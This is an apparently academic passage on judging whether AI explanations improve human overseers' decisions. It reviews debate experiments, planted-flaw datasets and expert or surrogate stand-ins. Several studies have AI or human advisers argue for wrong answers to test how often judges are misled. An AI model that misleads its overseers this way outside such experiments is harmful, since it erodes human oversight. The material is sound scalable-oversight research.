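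Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, allowed much more time. Their 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Those who could also use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with ordinary internet access, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four sets of questions where the researchers had scores from experts, who worked without AI, the novices with AI did better than the experts. Time and the open web therefore left the other novices far short of what was possible. (Most of those who did the written tasks were staff on an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers, so they may not have made the best use of their hours.)

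Letting the overseer study with an AI assistant would probably produce better-informed second decisions, but it would also let the assistant's mistakes into the reference, especially if the same system wrote the explanation under test. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) showed participants long answers from a version of GPT-4, told them that the model was usually but not always right, and had them check the answers online. After checking, participants were more confident in the model's answers, even when the answers were wrong. GPT-4 is an old model, but the problem was how people searched and read, and a more capable model's errors would presumably be harder to spot.

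Researchers can reduce this risk by withholding the AI's recommendation until the overseer has studied the evidence. They can't do that here, because the method needs a second decision from the same person who already made a first decision based on the AI's explanation.

It would help to check whether the overseer has understood the material before accepting the second decision as a reference. Allcott and Taubinsky's quiz tested understanding of a single subtraction. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose a more demanding check for AI developers. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of research, who would have to explain it without AI assistance, much as in an oral thesis examination. An overseer could face similar questions about the pump records. Researchers would then have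 to decide what to do with the cases where the overseer failed. Dropping them would leave mostly easy cases, as happens when panels discard split votes.

### Biases in the second decision

Loyalty to the first choice is the most obvious bias. Someone who has just decided to close a pump may read the records looking for reasons to have closed it. Suppose that a share a of first decisions match what the overseer would decide on an unprejudiced second look, and that in a fraction λ of the remaining cases the overseer clings to the first answer anyway. The agreement score is then

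$$A' = a + \lambda(1 - a).$$

If a is 0.6 without an explanation and 0.8 with one, and λ is 0.25 in both groups, the scores are 0.70 and 0.85. Loyalty has raised both scores and cut the gain from 20 points to 15. The more worrying case is an explanation that has no effect on accuracy but gives people arguments for defending their first answer. If a is 0.6 in both groups, and λ is 0.25 without the explanation and 0.5 with it, the scores are 0.70 and 0.80, so the explanation appears to add 10 points.

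Allcott and Taubinsky tested whether people stay loyal to their first choice by having some participants skip the first round of choices and go straight to the information. Their later choices were statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had chosen twice, so an initial choice doesn't always create loyalty. But it is easy to abandon a choice of light bulb made a few minutes earlier that nobody had to justify. An overseer who has put a reason on record, or approved an action that is now hard to undo, has a stronger motive to defend the original decision.

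The order and selection of materials matter for a similar reason. An overseer who reads about the warning light first and the maintenance log forty pages later may judge the log by whether it fits the warning. Researchers can randomize the order for each overseer, as Allcott and Taubinsky did with their two screens, and see whether the decisions change. Selection is harder to fix, since somebody has to decide what "all the materials" includes. Asking people with opposing views to vet the file, as in the deliberative poll, guards against slanted arguments but not against the omission of facts that none of them knows. Including arguments for both answers can help an overseer who leans the wrong way. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, such arguments improved accuracy on questions where the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

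More material can also make a decision worse. Redlawsk and Lau found that gathering the most information about all the candidates was usually the least effective strategy for voting correctly, though theories of rational choice had led them to expect it might help. Their participants were working against the clock, and the researchers scored them with the formula, which counts more topics for people who looked up more, so a patient reader of a well-organised file might do better. But an overseer who is tired or swamped may fall back on a simple rule, and could make a poorer decision at the end of a twelve-hour day of reading than at noon. Several shorter sessions are probably better than one long one.

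The overseer must also decide when to stop reading. Nobody can know whether the next document would change their mind without reading it. Redlawsk and Lau consider stopping once further information no longer shifts one's opinion, and point out that this rule depends on the unread material resembling what came before. But the inspection record of the cracked shaft could be the last page in the box. If overseers stop whenever they feel ready, the confident ones will stop first, though they may have the most need to continue. A fixed minimum time and a list of required documents would at least prevent this, but the list again depends on someone else's view of what is relevant.

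### Why the same person can't take the test twice

If the same manager decides about the same pump without an explanation, then with one, then with all the records, researchers can't treat the three decisions as independent, because the manager can't unlearn what they have already seen. Learning also carries over between cases. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who rated answers with AI assistance got better over time, until the assistance no longer helped them. If everyone decides without explanations first, improvement from practice may look like a benefit of the explanations, while the reverse order may hide a real benefit.

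Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning overseers to separate groups that decide with no explanation, with the explanation, or after full study, and comparing the shares that choose each option. Suppose that 80% of managers would wait after full study, 75% with the explanation, and 40% with neither. The explanation has moved the group towards the informed decision, but the shares don't show how many managers given the explanation decided as they would have after full study. That number could be anywhere from 55% to 95%, because mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out. Using separate groups therefore replaces each overseer's own informed decision, which was the reason for choosing this method, with an average over other people.

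Matched cases let researchers compare two decisions by the same manager. The manager decides about one pump from the explanation and about another after studying it thoroughly. Both pumps have the same chance of failure and the same consequences, and researchers randomise which pump gets which treatment. This works only if the manager would regard the two cases as equivalent, and small differences, such as which neighbourhood loses its water, can spoil the match. The most sensible course is to combine the designs. Most overseers can decide about the same case twice, first from the explanation and then after full study, while a smaller group goes straight to full study. If the larger group's second decisions resemble the smaller group's decisions, loyalty to the first decision and leftover effects of the explanation are probably small. Allcott and Taubinsky included this check in their experiment,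 and it required only 15% of their sample.

### If time is enough, was the explanation needed?

The main objection to this method, more fundamental than these biases, is that it seems to provide a trustworthy reference only in the cases where explanations matter least. An informed re-decision is trustworthy only if the overseer can absorb all the relevant information, given time. But an overseer who can do that could have read the records instead of relying on the explanation. When the overseer could never absorb the information, the explanation is indispensable, but the second decision is also made without understanding the situation.

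An overseer with unlimited time could in principle learn almost any subject, even if that meant earning an engineering degree, but researchers won't wait four years for a reference judgment on a pump. In practice, the method is limited to what an overseer can learn within the budget for study, which varies between overseers.

A better reply is that one of the main purposes of explanations is to save time. Bowman and colleagues allowed five minutes per question about a long story to participants who could all have answered more reliably by reading it. Similarly, an overseer who receives two hundred deference queries a day can study any one of them but not all. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their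 new code. In leading open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that the amount of code had grown while human review comments per line had declined. The engineers who approve that code could presumably understand most of it, but they don't have time to read it.

For overseers like these, the informed re-decision measures the right thing. Researchers could draw a hundred queries from a day's work, have one group decide each query in two minutes with the explanation and another in two minutes without it, and compare both groups' decisions with those made after an unhurried reading. Adding groups that get ten minutes or an hour but no explanation would show how much reading time the explanation replaces. A summary that lets people reach in two minutes the decision they would otherwise reach in an hour is valuable, even though they could have decided without it.

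The reply doesn't apply to the manager who can't interpret vibration records. A good summary for someone who could have read the originals may leave out background that this manager lacks. And if the summary leads the manager to believe something false, he or she is unlikely to discover the mistake by spending more time with the records.

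## Tasks whose decisive facts the experimenters conceal

In hidden-fact tasks, the experimenters write the records themselves, so they can tell at once whether a summary of them is wrong. For example, they could invent a pump at a waterworks, write its whole file, and mention a cracked shaft in only one inspection record. An AI system reads the file and explains the situation to the manager, who sees everything except that record. Before the manager reads the explanation, the experimenters decide that the pump should be shut down, so the explanation can't influence the reference decision.

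The experimenters also control how much information the manager lacks. They can withhold one page or fifty, and they can show other managers the complete file to see what they decide with full information. Because the pump is fictional, nobody can already know about the crack, which is harder to guarantee with real questions. In their work on confirmation bias, Recchia and colleagues reanalysed data from earlier research that had been optimistic about simple oversight methods. They found that the human evaluators had probably done well partly because they knew things the AI didn't.

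Other researchers can repeat the test with different managers, another AI system or a reworded explanation. They can also instruct the AI to argue for the wrong decision, which would be reckless with a real pump, and count how many managers it misleads. But the results are useful only if the experimenters' answer is right and the invented case resembles real ones.

### Nine criteria for a good task

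Irving and Askell list nine criteria in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They had debates in mind, but most of the criteria also apply to explanations, with the AI system in place of the debaters.

| Criterion | Reason |
|---|---|
| The experimenters know the true answer | Otherwise nobody can measure success |
| False answers are plausible | Otherwise the truth wins however poor the judge is |
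| The debaters know more than the judge | Otherwise the judge could answer directly |
| A complete proof wouldn't fit into the debate | Otherwise one side can settle the matter alone |
| The judge can check some facts | Nobody can usefully debate a coin flip that the judge never saw |
| Liars don't give themselves away | An AI would not have a human liar's tone of voice or hesitation |
| There are enough questions, judges and debaters | Small samples can't show whether a method works |
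| The task tests a known bias (optional) | Debate might reduce the bias or amplify it |
| The task is realistic (ideally) | The results should apply to the questions people will ask AI |

Some of these criteria conflict. A question with an answer that everyone accepts often has no convincing alternative, and realistic questions are hard to find in large numbers. The criterion about proofs is easy to overlook when testing explanations. If a single inspection record decides the case, the AI system can attach that page and the manager can settle the case by reading it, so the test shows little about the system's explanations. A better task spreads the evidence over more documents than the manager has time to read.

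Irving and Askell informally tried two tasks. In the first, two people who could see a photograph argued over whether it showed a cat or a dog, and a judge who couldn't see it checked a single pixel at the end. The honest debater usually won. But a judge could spoil the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, since people struggle to lie that fast. In the second task, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and a layperson judging them picked the liar after misunderstanding the question. The photograph task has an indisputable answer but little in common with real decisions. The expert debate is more realistic, but the judge's mistake had little to do with how well either side argued.

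### How QuALITY's answers came about

Most of the experiments with concealed facts have used QuALITY, the collection of questions about long texts that Bowman and colleagues also used. To make it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers, mostly with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. The writers read each story or article in full and wrote ten questions about it, each with four possible answers. They earned bonuses for questions that people could answer after a careful reading but not after a quick one.

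Two groups of readers then checked every question. Five readers each had 45 seconds, mostly to skim or search the text. Another three (five for questions set aside for evaluating models) read the whole text without a time limit, answered the question, and said whether it had a single best answer. Pang and colleagues kept a question only if more than half of the votes went to one answer and most of the untimed readers thought the question was clear. That left 6,737 of 7,620 questions (88.4%). The half that most of the timed readers got wrong became the hard subset.

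The majority answer became the final label, and it differed from the writer's own answer on about 4% of questions. To see how well people could do, Pang and colleagues had three new readers answer each of 367 questions with the whole story in front of them. The majority of the three matched the label on 93.5% of questions overall, but on only 89.1% of the hard ones.

The label is therefore closer to a small panel's judgment than to a physical fact such as a crack in a shaft. In one question, readers choose what showed a retired space pilot's humility. The options include his surprise at being a celebrity in a bar and his behaviour when he received a gold watch. The story establishes what he did, but readers have to decide which of these counts as humility. The untimed readers also earned a bonus for agreeing with the majority, which encouraged careful reading but rewarded guessing what others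 would say.

### Judges who could not read the story

The earliest of these experiments concealed the story only partly. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had writers argue for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one, and back each argument with short extracts from the story. Online workers then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. Some saw only the story, some also saw the extracts, and some saw the arguments as well. The extracts improved accuracy, but the arguments did not improve it further.

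Each writer had argued without seeing the other side's argument, so perhaps the workers needed rebuttals. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added rebuttals, allowed up to five minutes per judgment, and kept only the better half of its judges. The judges chose correctly 72.2% of the time with arguments and rebuttals and 74.8% with only the story and extracts, a difference that was not statistically significant.

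Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the entire story from the judge. The judge could read only what the debaters wrote and the passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. The debaters answered each other over several rounds until the judge was ready to decide. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, after seeing only 3.5% of the story on average. In 96 comparison sessions with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were right 74% of the time.

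These results are compatible with the earlier ones because the studies made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues found that arguments didn't add anything to well-chosen extracts. Michael and colleagues found that two opposed experts were better than one who may be lying, but they had no group that saw only the quotations. The single adviser is closer to a deference query, in which one system usually explains and nobody argues back.

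No judge could be expected to reach 100%, since some of the answers in the key were doubtful. After each debate, the debaters rated the official answer from 1 (definitely incorrect) to 5 (definitely correct). In 10% of cases they chose 3, meaning that the answer was arguable. Another 3% of the ratings were lower: 1% were a 2, and 2% were a 1. Michael and colleagues counted each arguable question as a coin toss, which gives a ceiling of

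$$1 - (0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.01 + 0.02) = 0.92.$$

The experimenters report the ceiling as about 92.5%, presumably from unrounded figures. The true ceiling may be higher, because people could sometimes guess the official answer even when they thought it was wrong. Judges covered about 80% of the distance from guessing (50%) to the reported ceiling with debate, and 56% with one adviser. This is a fairer description of the debates than saying judges failed 16% of the time.

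When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the advantage of debate disappeared. Judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with a single adviser. They did better when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer than for the right one (87% against 74%), probably because its lies were easy to spot. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer misled judges 40% of the time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) therefore made the AI debaters more persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech, and the researchers used the one that a model rated most convincing. Human judges were now right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with one adviser. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, but they answered a separate batch of 24 questions, so that figure is only a rough baseline.

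Khan and colleagues also tested AI judges with quotations, arguments, or both. The judges did much better with quotations alone than with both, because arguments gave the wrong side more ways to mislead. They did worst with arguments alone. Together with the results for extracts, this suggests that an explanation helps an overseer mainly by delivering the relevant facts in a form the overseer can trust. Researchers could detect this only because they knew the answers and could vary what the judges saw.

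### Planted flaws and fictional crimes

Experimenters can also hide an error in otherwise sound work, so that they know why the work is wrong. Suppose an overseer refuses to send a file because the date format looks odd, when the real problem is that the file contains private invoices. The agreement score counts this as a success. If the experimenters planted the invoices, they can ask the overseer to point to the problem and check whether the explanation conveyed it.

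*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five collections of worked answers with known errors, and the researchers established the errors differently in each. For 95 problems, mostly mathematical and scientific, GPT-4 inserted an error into an expert's solution, and the researchers checked that it was where the model claimed. In four cases, the corrupted solution still reached the correct result. For 191 graduate-level science questions, specialists revised GPT-4's misleading solutions to make the flaws harder for non-experts to spot. For 648 programming problems, half the solutions contained a planted bug, and the researchers ran test cases to confirm that each bug made the program fail. Two programmers then reviewed every solution, and a university lecturer settled the 32 cases where either or both disagreed with the original label.

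The other two collections contain errors that AI models made on their own. In one, at least two specialists reviewed every sentence of arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Of the 2,383 sentences about surgery, both reviewers objected to 598 and only one objected to another 479, so reviewers often disagreed about what counted as a flaw.

In the other, practising clinicians answered 319 multiple-choice questions from medical exams, spending a median of 29 minutes on each. On 97 of the questions, neither of the two clinicians chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues marked these as unreliable and left them out of their results, without claiming to know who was right. Many of the clinicians worked in Britain, while the questions assumed American practice. The selection method may also have contributed, because the researchers chose questions so that GPT-4,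 a good model, would disagree with the key on 80% of them, which tends to pick out mistakes in the key as well as mistakes by the model.

A computer program can check some answers more reliably than any reader. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems, where a solution counts as correct if it passes the tests, and visual puzzles, where it must match a hidden grid exactly. Tests can miss bugs, but checking the answers doesn't require anyone to interpret a story. The judge, also an AI model, sees the whole problem and the proposed solution, so it is limited by its ability rather than by missing facts.

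Fiction lets experimenters put a decisive fact into a more natural setting. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) uses four detective stories. In one, a school's star quarterback disappears. His mother says that his packed lunch never left the kitchen, but it is in his locker at school. She had locked him in a room at home to stop him from playing. The reference is the culprit named in the story author's written solution. Liu and colleagues had AI models debate whether the culprit or an innocent suspect was guilty, in front of people who hadn't read the story. The innocent suspect was the one readers of a mystery website had accused most often.

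Each of the 369 judges saw one of 68 debates. In 64 of them, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to make them wordier, add jargon or logical fallacies, or exploit first impressions. This moved judges towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with an interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The researchers had kept only rewrites that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so less carefully chosen ones might have a smaller effect. The estimate doesn't depend on the written solutions, because it counts movement towards the rewritten side whether or not that side was right.

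The study's accuracy figures do depend on the solutions, and they are harder to interpret. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order. But each story used only one order, and the culprit's accuser spoke first in two of the four, so those two mysteries may have been easier.

### Where a known answer can mislead

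When a question is ambiguous, judges must partly guess what its writer meant. Michael and colleagues explicitly asked their judges to pick the answer that the question writer had marked as correct. Judges who know how people write exam questions then have an advantage unrelated to the explanation. Real deference queries have no such question writer. If the manager doesn't understand what the AI system is asking, the system has to find out what the manager needs, because the answer depends on it.

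Researchers can filter out ambiguous questions. Khan and colleagues kept a question only if the official answer matched the writer's and every untimed reader had chosen it and called the question clear. They also required that most hurried readers had answered wrongly and that the question needed more than a sentence or so of context to answer. This filtering made the answer key much more reliable, but it removed debatable questions and left only 200 for all their experiments with people. Such a set is acceptable for testing whether an explanation conveys the facts, as long as nobody treats the scores as typical of difficult decisions.

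AI models may also have memorised the texts. The stories are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues think GPT-4 had probably seen them in training. They consider this harmless for AI debaters, which have the story anyway, but a problem for AI judges, which aren't supposed to know it. In a test of explanations, memorisation matters in both roles, because a system may describe a familiar plot better than an unfamiliar maintenance file. Khan and colleagues checked their AI judges by giving them the questions without the story. The judges scored 48%, no better than guessing. Newer models need the same check, and using newly written material is safer.

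Having all the facts in one passage can also make these tasks unlike real oversight. Each story contains everything relevant and never changes, so software can instantly check a quotation against it. Khan and colleagues warn that without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. An overseer's evidence may be scattered across sensor logs, emails and a colleague's memory, with some of it wrong or missing. Even within a story, quotations can't prove everything. In one of Parrish and colleagues' examples, the wrong answer says that an alien ship is delivering its passengers to bounty hunters. The honest side replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which no extract can show. The manager would face the same difficulty with a claim that nobody has ever found a crack in the shaft.

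People who know they are in an experiment may also look for a trap. Partway through the medical reviews for *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model did poorly on these questions. One clinician, who reviewed every question, agreed with the model 69.1% of the time before the warning and 57.6% afterwards, while agreement with the answer key rose from 45.6% to 57.6%. The other clinicians, as a group, didn't change noticeably. If half the pumps in a test have cracked shafts, managers may become more suspicious than they would be at work, where almost every request is harmless. Including fewer dangerous cases makes the test more realistic but requires more participants for a precise result.

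### From a hidden fact to a correct decision

The reference judgment for a deference query is a decision, which depends on the value of the outcomes as well as on the facts. For example, closing the waterworks pump loses 10, while a failure loses 30 by the manager's estimate or 50 by the engineers'. The manager should therefore close the pump if the chance of failure is above one third, and the engineers if it is above one fifth. They should all close it if a crack makes failure almost certain, but only the engineers should if the crack puts the chance at 25%. Experimenters can use only facts so alarming that everyone would agree, but this leaves out most of the hard decisions. Otherwise they have to specify how much each outcome is worth.

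Experimental economists use a standard method, called induced values, to set how much a participant values a good. Vernon Smith, who set out the theory in 1976, wanted to compare real trading with what economic theory predicts, but he couldn't observe how much each buyer valued a good, so he assigned the values himself. For example, the experimenter promises to buy a worthless token from a participant for $5, and a participant who buys one for $3 keeps the $2 difference. The token is then worth $5 to that participant, regardless of their own tastes. The method works only if participants want more money, understand how their choices affect their pay, and care more about the pay than about other things at stake, such as boredom or pleasing the researcher.

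The same method can fix the correct answer to an approve-or-refuse query. Suppose that the AI system asks permission to run the pump overnight. A participant who approves earns $1 if the pump holds and loses $4 from a starting balance if it fails. Refusing earns nothing. If q is the chance of failure given the full file, approving has an expected value of

$$(1-q) \times 1 - q \times 4 = 1 - 5q,$$

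so it is correct to approve when q is below 0.2. If a failure costs $12 instead, the expected value is 1 − 13q and the limit falls to about 0.08.

| Hidden inspection record | Chance of failure | Value of approving if failure costs $4 | Correct decision | Value of approving if failure costs $12 | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crack | 0.02 | +$0.90 | Approve | +$0.74 | Approve |
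| Hairline crack | 0.10 | +$0.50 | Approve | −$0.30 | Refuse |
| Deep crack | 0.60 | −$2.00 | Refuse | −$6.80 | Refuse |

Even when the record is the same, the correct decision about a hairline crack can be to approve or to refuse, depending on the payoffs. If a failure costs $4, approving despite the crack is still correct, even on the one night in ten when the pump fails.

In their follow-up experiment, Parrish and colleagues used payoffs in a similar way. They let judges decline to answer, and first set the rewards so that declining was the better choice only when a judge was less than 60% sure. The judges turned out to be more confident than expected, so the researchers raised the threshold to 75% and told them about the change. Judges declined about 7% or 8% of the time before the change and 20% to 26% afterwards. Part of the increase may have come from the researchers' reminder that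 declining was far better than a wrong answer. But the increase still shows how much decisions can shift with the incentives when the kind of question and evidence stays the same.

Few experiments on oversight have made pay depend strongly on the decision. In the single-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues paid $0.15 per question plus $0.40 for a correct answer, so most of a good judge's earnings depended on being right. Liu and colleagues paid $4.50, plus $0.50 for naming the culprit. Michael and colleagues paid by the hour and relied on a leaderboard, which probably motivated competitive debaters but might not motivate others.

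Even well-designed payments can't fully replace a person's own attitudes. Someone who hates losing money may refuse to run a pump with a hairline crack despite favourable odds. One remedy is to pay in lottery tickets for a single prize, since each extra ticket adds the same chance of winning. Professional habits are harder to overcome. An experienced engineer may refuse to run any cracked pump, regardless of the figures in the table, and an experimenter would be wrong to score this as a failure of the explanation.

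Showing some participants the complete file would reveal this problem. If only 85% of them make the decision in the table, the other 15% have misunderstood the payoffs, can't use the facts, or are following their own values. An explanation that leads 85% of other participants to that decision is then about as effective as the complete file.

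## Whether a better-informed stand-in can speak for the overseer

Researchers who use an expert panel as the reference assume that the experts know more than the overseer but share the overseer's values. Some economists have had to state this assumption explicitly because they use experts' purchases to infer what everyone else would buy with better information.

### What pharmacists buy

In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin for $6.29 and 100 tablets of its own aspirin, with the same dose and active ingredient, for $1.99. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2014) examined whether people who pay the higher price are making a mistake, by combining the purchases that American households scanned between 2004 and 2011 with surveys of the shoppers' occupations and knowledge. The average shopper chose a national brand of headache remedy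 over a store brand 26% of the time. Pharmacists did so 9% of the time, and even that may overstate their preference for national brands, because other people in the household do some of the shopping and store brands sometimes sell out. Among pharmacists living alone, the share was 5%, though there were only 22 of them.

In the model behind the study, a shopper buys the national brand if the extra benefit he or she expects from it, Δv, is at least as large as the extra price. The true extra benefit, Δṽ, may be larger or smaller than the shopper thinks. Nobody can observe it directly, so Bronnenberg and colleagues assume that experts perceive it correctly and that it is the same for everyone else:

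$$\Delta\tilde{v}_{\text{expert}} = \Delta\tilde{v}_{\text{layperson}}$$

The condition that experts and laypeople share the same preferences has to hold only after researchers adjust for differences they can observe, such as income. If it does, any remaining gap between the two groups' choices comes from laypeople's mistakes. But if their tastes still differ, the gap reflects both tastes and mistakes, and purchase records alone can't separate the two.

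Much of the study goes into making the condition believable. Bronnenberg and colleagues compared purchases of products that matched on every recorded attribute except brand and package size, within the same chain, market and quarter, and adjusted for income and other household characteristics. Pharmacists and physicians were still 15 percentage points more likely to choose the store brand. Lawyers, who resemble physicians in income and schooling but lack medical training, bought fewer store brands. The effect also appeared among health workers who were not currently employed, so staff discounts and free samples probably don't explain it. General thrift doesn't either, since working in healthcare did not predict buying store-brand salt and sugar.

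One further check looked only at shoppers who knew the active ingredient of all five leading brands and fully agreed that store brands are just as safe. Among them, the effect of a medical occupation shrank by more than 70% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Laypeople who know what pharmacists know seem to shop much as pharmacists do. (The belief about safety is partly an opinion, so this check may also have picked out people with a pharmacist's attitudes.)

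Aspirin is an unusually easy case, though, and one of the study's own examples helps explain why. Suppose a shopper would pay $100 to have tablets that work instead of tablets that don't, and believes the brand lowers the risk of a dud by five percentage points. The brand is then worth an extra 0.05 × $100 = $5 to this shopper, more than the $4.30 difference in price. A pharmacist who knows the risks are equal calculates 0 × $100 = 0, and would get zero with any other amount, so the result doesn't depend on how much someone minds a headache. At the waterworks, the chance of failure is 0.3, so it matters a great deal whether the manager multiplies it by 30 or by 50.

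The results for food fit this explanation. Chefs bought more store-brand salt, sugar and baking soda than other people, but across 241 categories of food and drink, being a chef lowered the probability of buying a national brand by only 2% on average. In 93 of those categories, the estimated effect was an increase. Many of these products differ in taste, so a chef's choice of jam is weak evidence of what a layperson would choose with a chef's knowledge.

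### The counterfactual normative consumer

A researcher doesn't have to copy the expert's decision outright. In *Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?* (2019), Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky describe what they call the "counterfactual normative consumer" approach. Researchers pick a group whose choices they are willing to treat as unbiased, estimate how choices vary with knowledge among otherwise similar people, and predict what each of the others would do with the unbiased group's knowledge. If y_i is how much soda person i drinks, K_i is that person's score on a nutrition quiz, K* is a dietitian's score and β is the estimated effect of one more point, the prediction is

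$$y_i^* = y_i + \beta\,(K^* - K_i).$$

Someone who loves soda will still drink more than average after this adjustment, because it changes only the part of their consumption that depends on knowledge.

Allcott and colleagues applied the method to knowledge and self-control together. They predicted that the average American household would drink 31% to 37% less sweetened soda and similar drinks if it had a dietitian's knowledge and perfect self-control. The method's key weakness, which they acknowledge, is that β has to be a causal effect. People who care about their health may both read about nutrition and avoid soda, and a survey question about health can only partly correct for this. Counting weak self-control as a bias is also a value judgment. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge a dispute over whether policymakers should respect what people want now or what they want in the long run.

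Applying the same calculation to overseers would require data on several hundred managers who decided on similar pumps but differed in how much they knew about them. The calculation would estimate how a typical manager's decision changes with expertise, which may be enough to judge an explanation by its average effect. It can't show what a particular manager would decide, because its variables won't include facts specific to that manager, such as a promise to the local hospital.

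### Deciding as a patient would

When a patient can't make decisions, doctors in many countries ask a relative or other surrogate to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates a factual question in this standard, what the patient would have decided, from the ethical claim that the decision should be followed. Only the factual question matters for a reference judgment. The people who live below the reservoir might well prefer the engineers' view of a pump failure to the manager's, but that is an argument about who should be the overseer.

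Surrogates answer the factual question rather badly. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) pooled 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and surrogates predicted their answers correctly 68% of the time. Neither being chosen by the patient nor having discussed treatment beforehand made surrogates more accurate. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, the same review found 79% accuracy for situations involving the patient's current health but only 58% for dementia. That drop matters for deference queries, which often concern situations that the overseer has neither faced nor discussed with anyone.

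Later evidence is similar. Among the studies collected in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, median agreement was 71%, ranging from 33% to 100%. The evidence on conversations is more mixed than the earlier review suggests. In a 1997 study, surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss values with a researcher. But research on couples cited in *I Wish I Knew* (2025) found that planning ahead for medical care did not predict how well people knew their partner's wishes. Introducing the engineers to the manager before they vote may help, but researchers shouldn't rely on it.

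Percentages like these can also overstate how well surrogates predict. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered whether the patient should receive a clot-dissolving drug. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 96% of the time. However, 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed yes would have been right 97.5% of the time.

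*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) tested a rule of this kind. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. It matched patients' answers in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates matched them in 78.4% of the same cases. Knowing the patient personally seems to have given surrogates no advantage over a rule based on what most Americans say they want. The comparison covered mostly familiar situations, such as coma, and the researchers sometimes had to decide whether a vaguely worded prognosis counted as good or bad, so the rule and surrogates may not perform equally well in harder cases.

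Relatives know the patient well but usually lack medical training, so physicians are a closer comparison to an expert panel. Shalowitz and colleagues report that several studies found physicians even less accurate than relatives. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (2026) cites a study in which the care orders in medical records matched patients' stated preferences only 30.2% of the time, although presumably some of the mismatches arose because nobody had asked the patients or recorded their answers.

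A stand-in is not at fault for every error. About 30% of patients change their own preferences unpredictably, according to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026), so some of surrogates' wrong predictions may be unavoidable. A surrogate may also understand the patient's wishes and still choose differently. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that some errors occur because surrogates and patients differ in their willingness to take risks. An engineer who knows exactly what the manager cares about could make the same kind of error.

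### Where doctors and patients draw the line

Some studies ask doctors and patients at what probability they would switch from one treatment to another. Both groups consider the same numbers, so they can't be disagreeing about the odds. *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) reviews 37 studies that compared the two groups, including several of this kind.

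| Point at which people would switch | Physicians | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year risk of local regrowth they would accept to avoid surgical removal of the rectum | 5% | 20% |
| Five-year risk of recurrence they would accept to avoid internal radiotherapy after surgery | 10% | 2% |
| Gain in five-year survival they would require before adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy | 5 points | 10 points |
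| Risk of recurrence they would accept to avoid routine removal of lymph nodes | 2.75% | 3% |

The rectal cancer patients would accept four times as much risk as the physicians, while the patients considering internal radiotherapy would accept a fifth as much. In the study of lymph nodes, patients and physicians hardly differed, and in two studies of chemotherapy they required the same number of extra years of life. Researchers therefore can't correct a panel's verdict by assuming that experts are always too cautious.

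Some of these differences may come from knowledge rather than values. A physician has seen many people live with a colostomy, the opening in the abdomen that this rectal surgery usually leaves, while a patient may only be able to imagine it. The comparisons are also rough, because more than half of the 37 studies used convenience samples, and some surveyed physicians by post and patients face to face.

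Physicians represent patients' preferences better when researchers ask them to predict those preferences instead of giving their own. In *Evaluating the concordance of physician judgments and patient preferences on AIDS/HIV therapy*, physicians chose between treatments as they thought patients would, and the importance they gave to each feature largely matched the importance patients had given it in an earlier survey. Researchers could likewise tell the engineers to decide as a waterworks manager would. But the match in the HIV study was between group averages. *Values and preferences for oral antithrombotic therapy in patients with atrial fibrillation* (2015) found wide variation among patients, and among physicians, in how they weighed strokes against bleeding. So even a panel that predicted the average manager's decision perfectly could be wrong about the manager who received the query.

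### Experts supply the probabilities, the overseer supplies the weights

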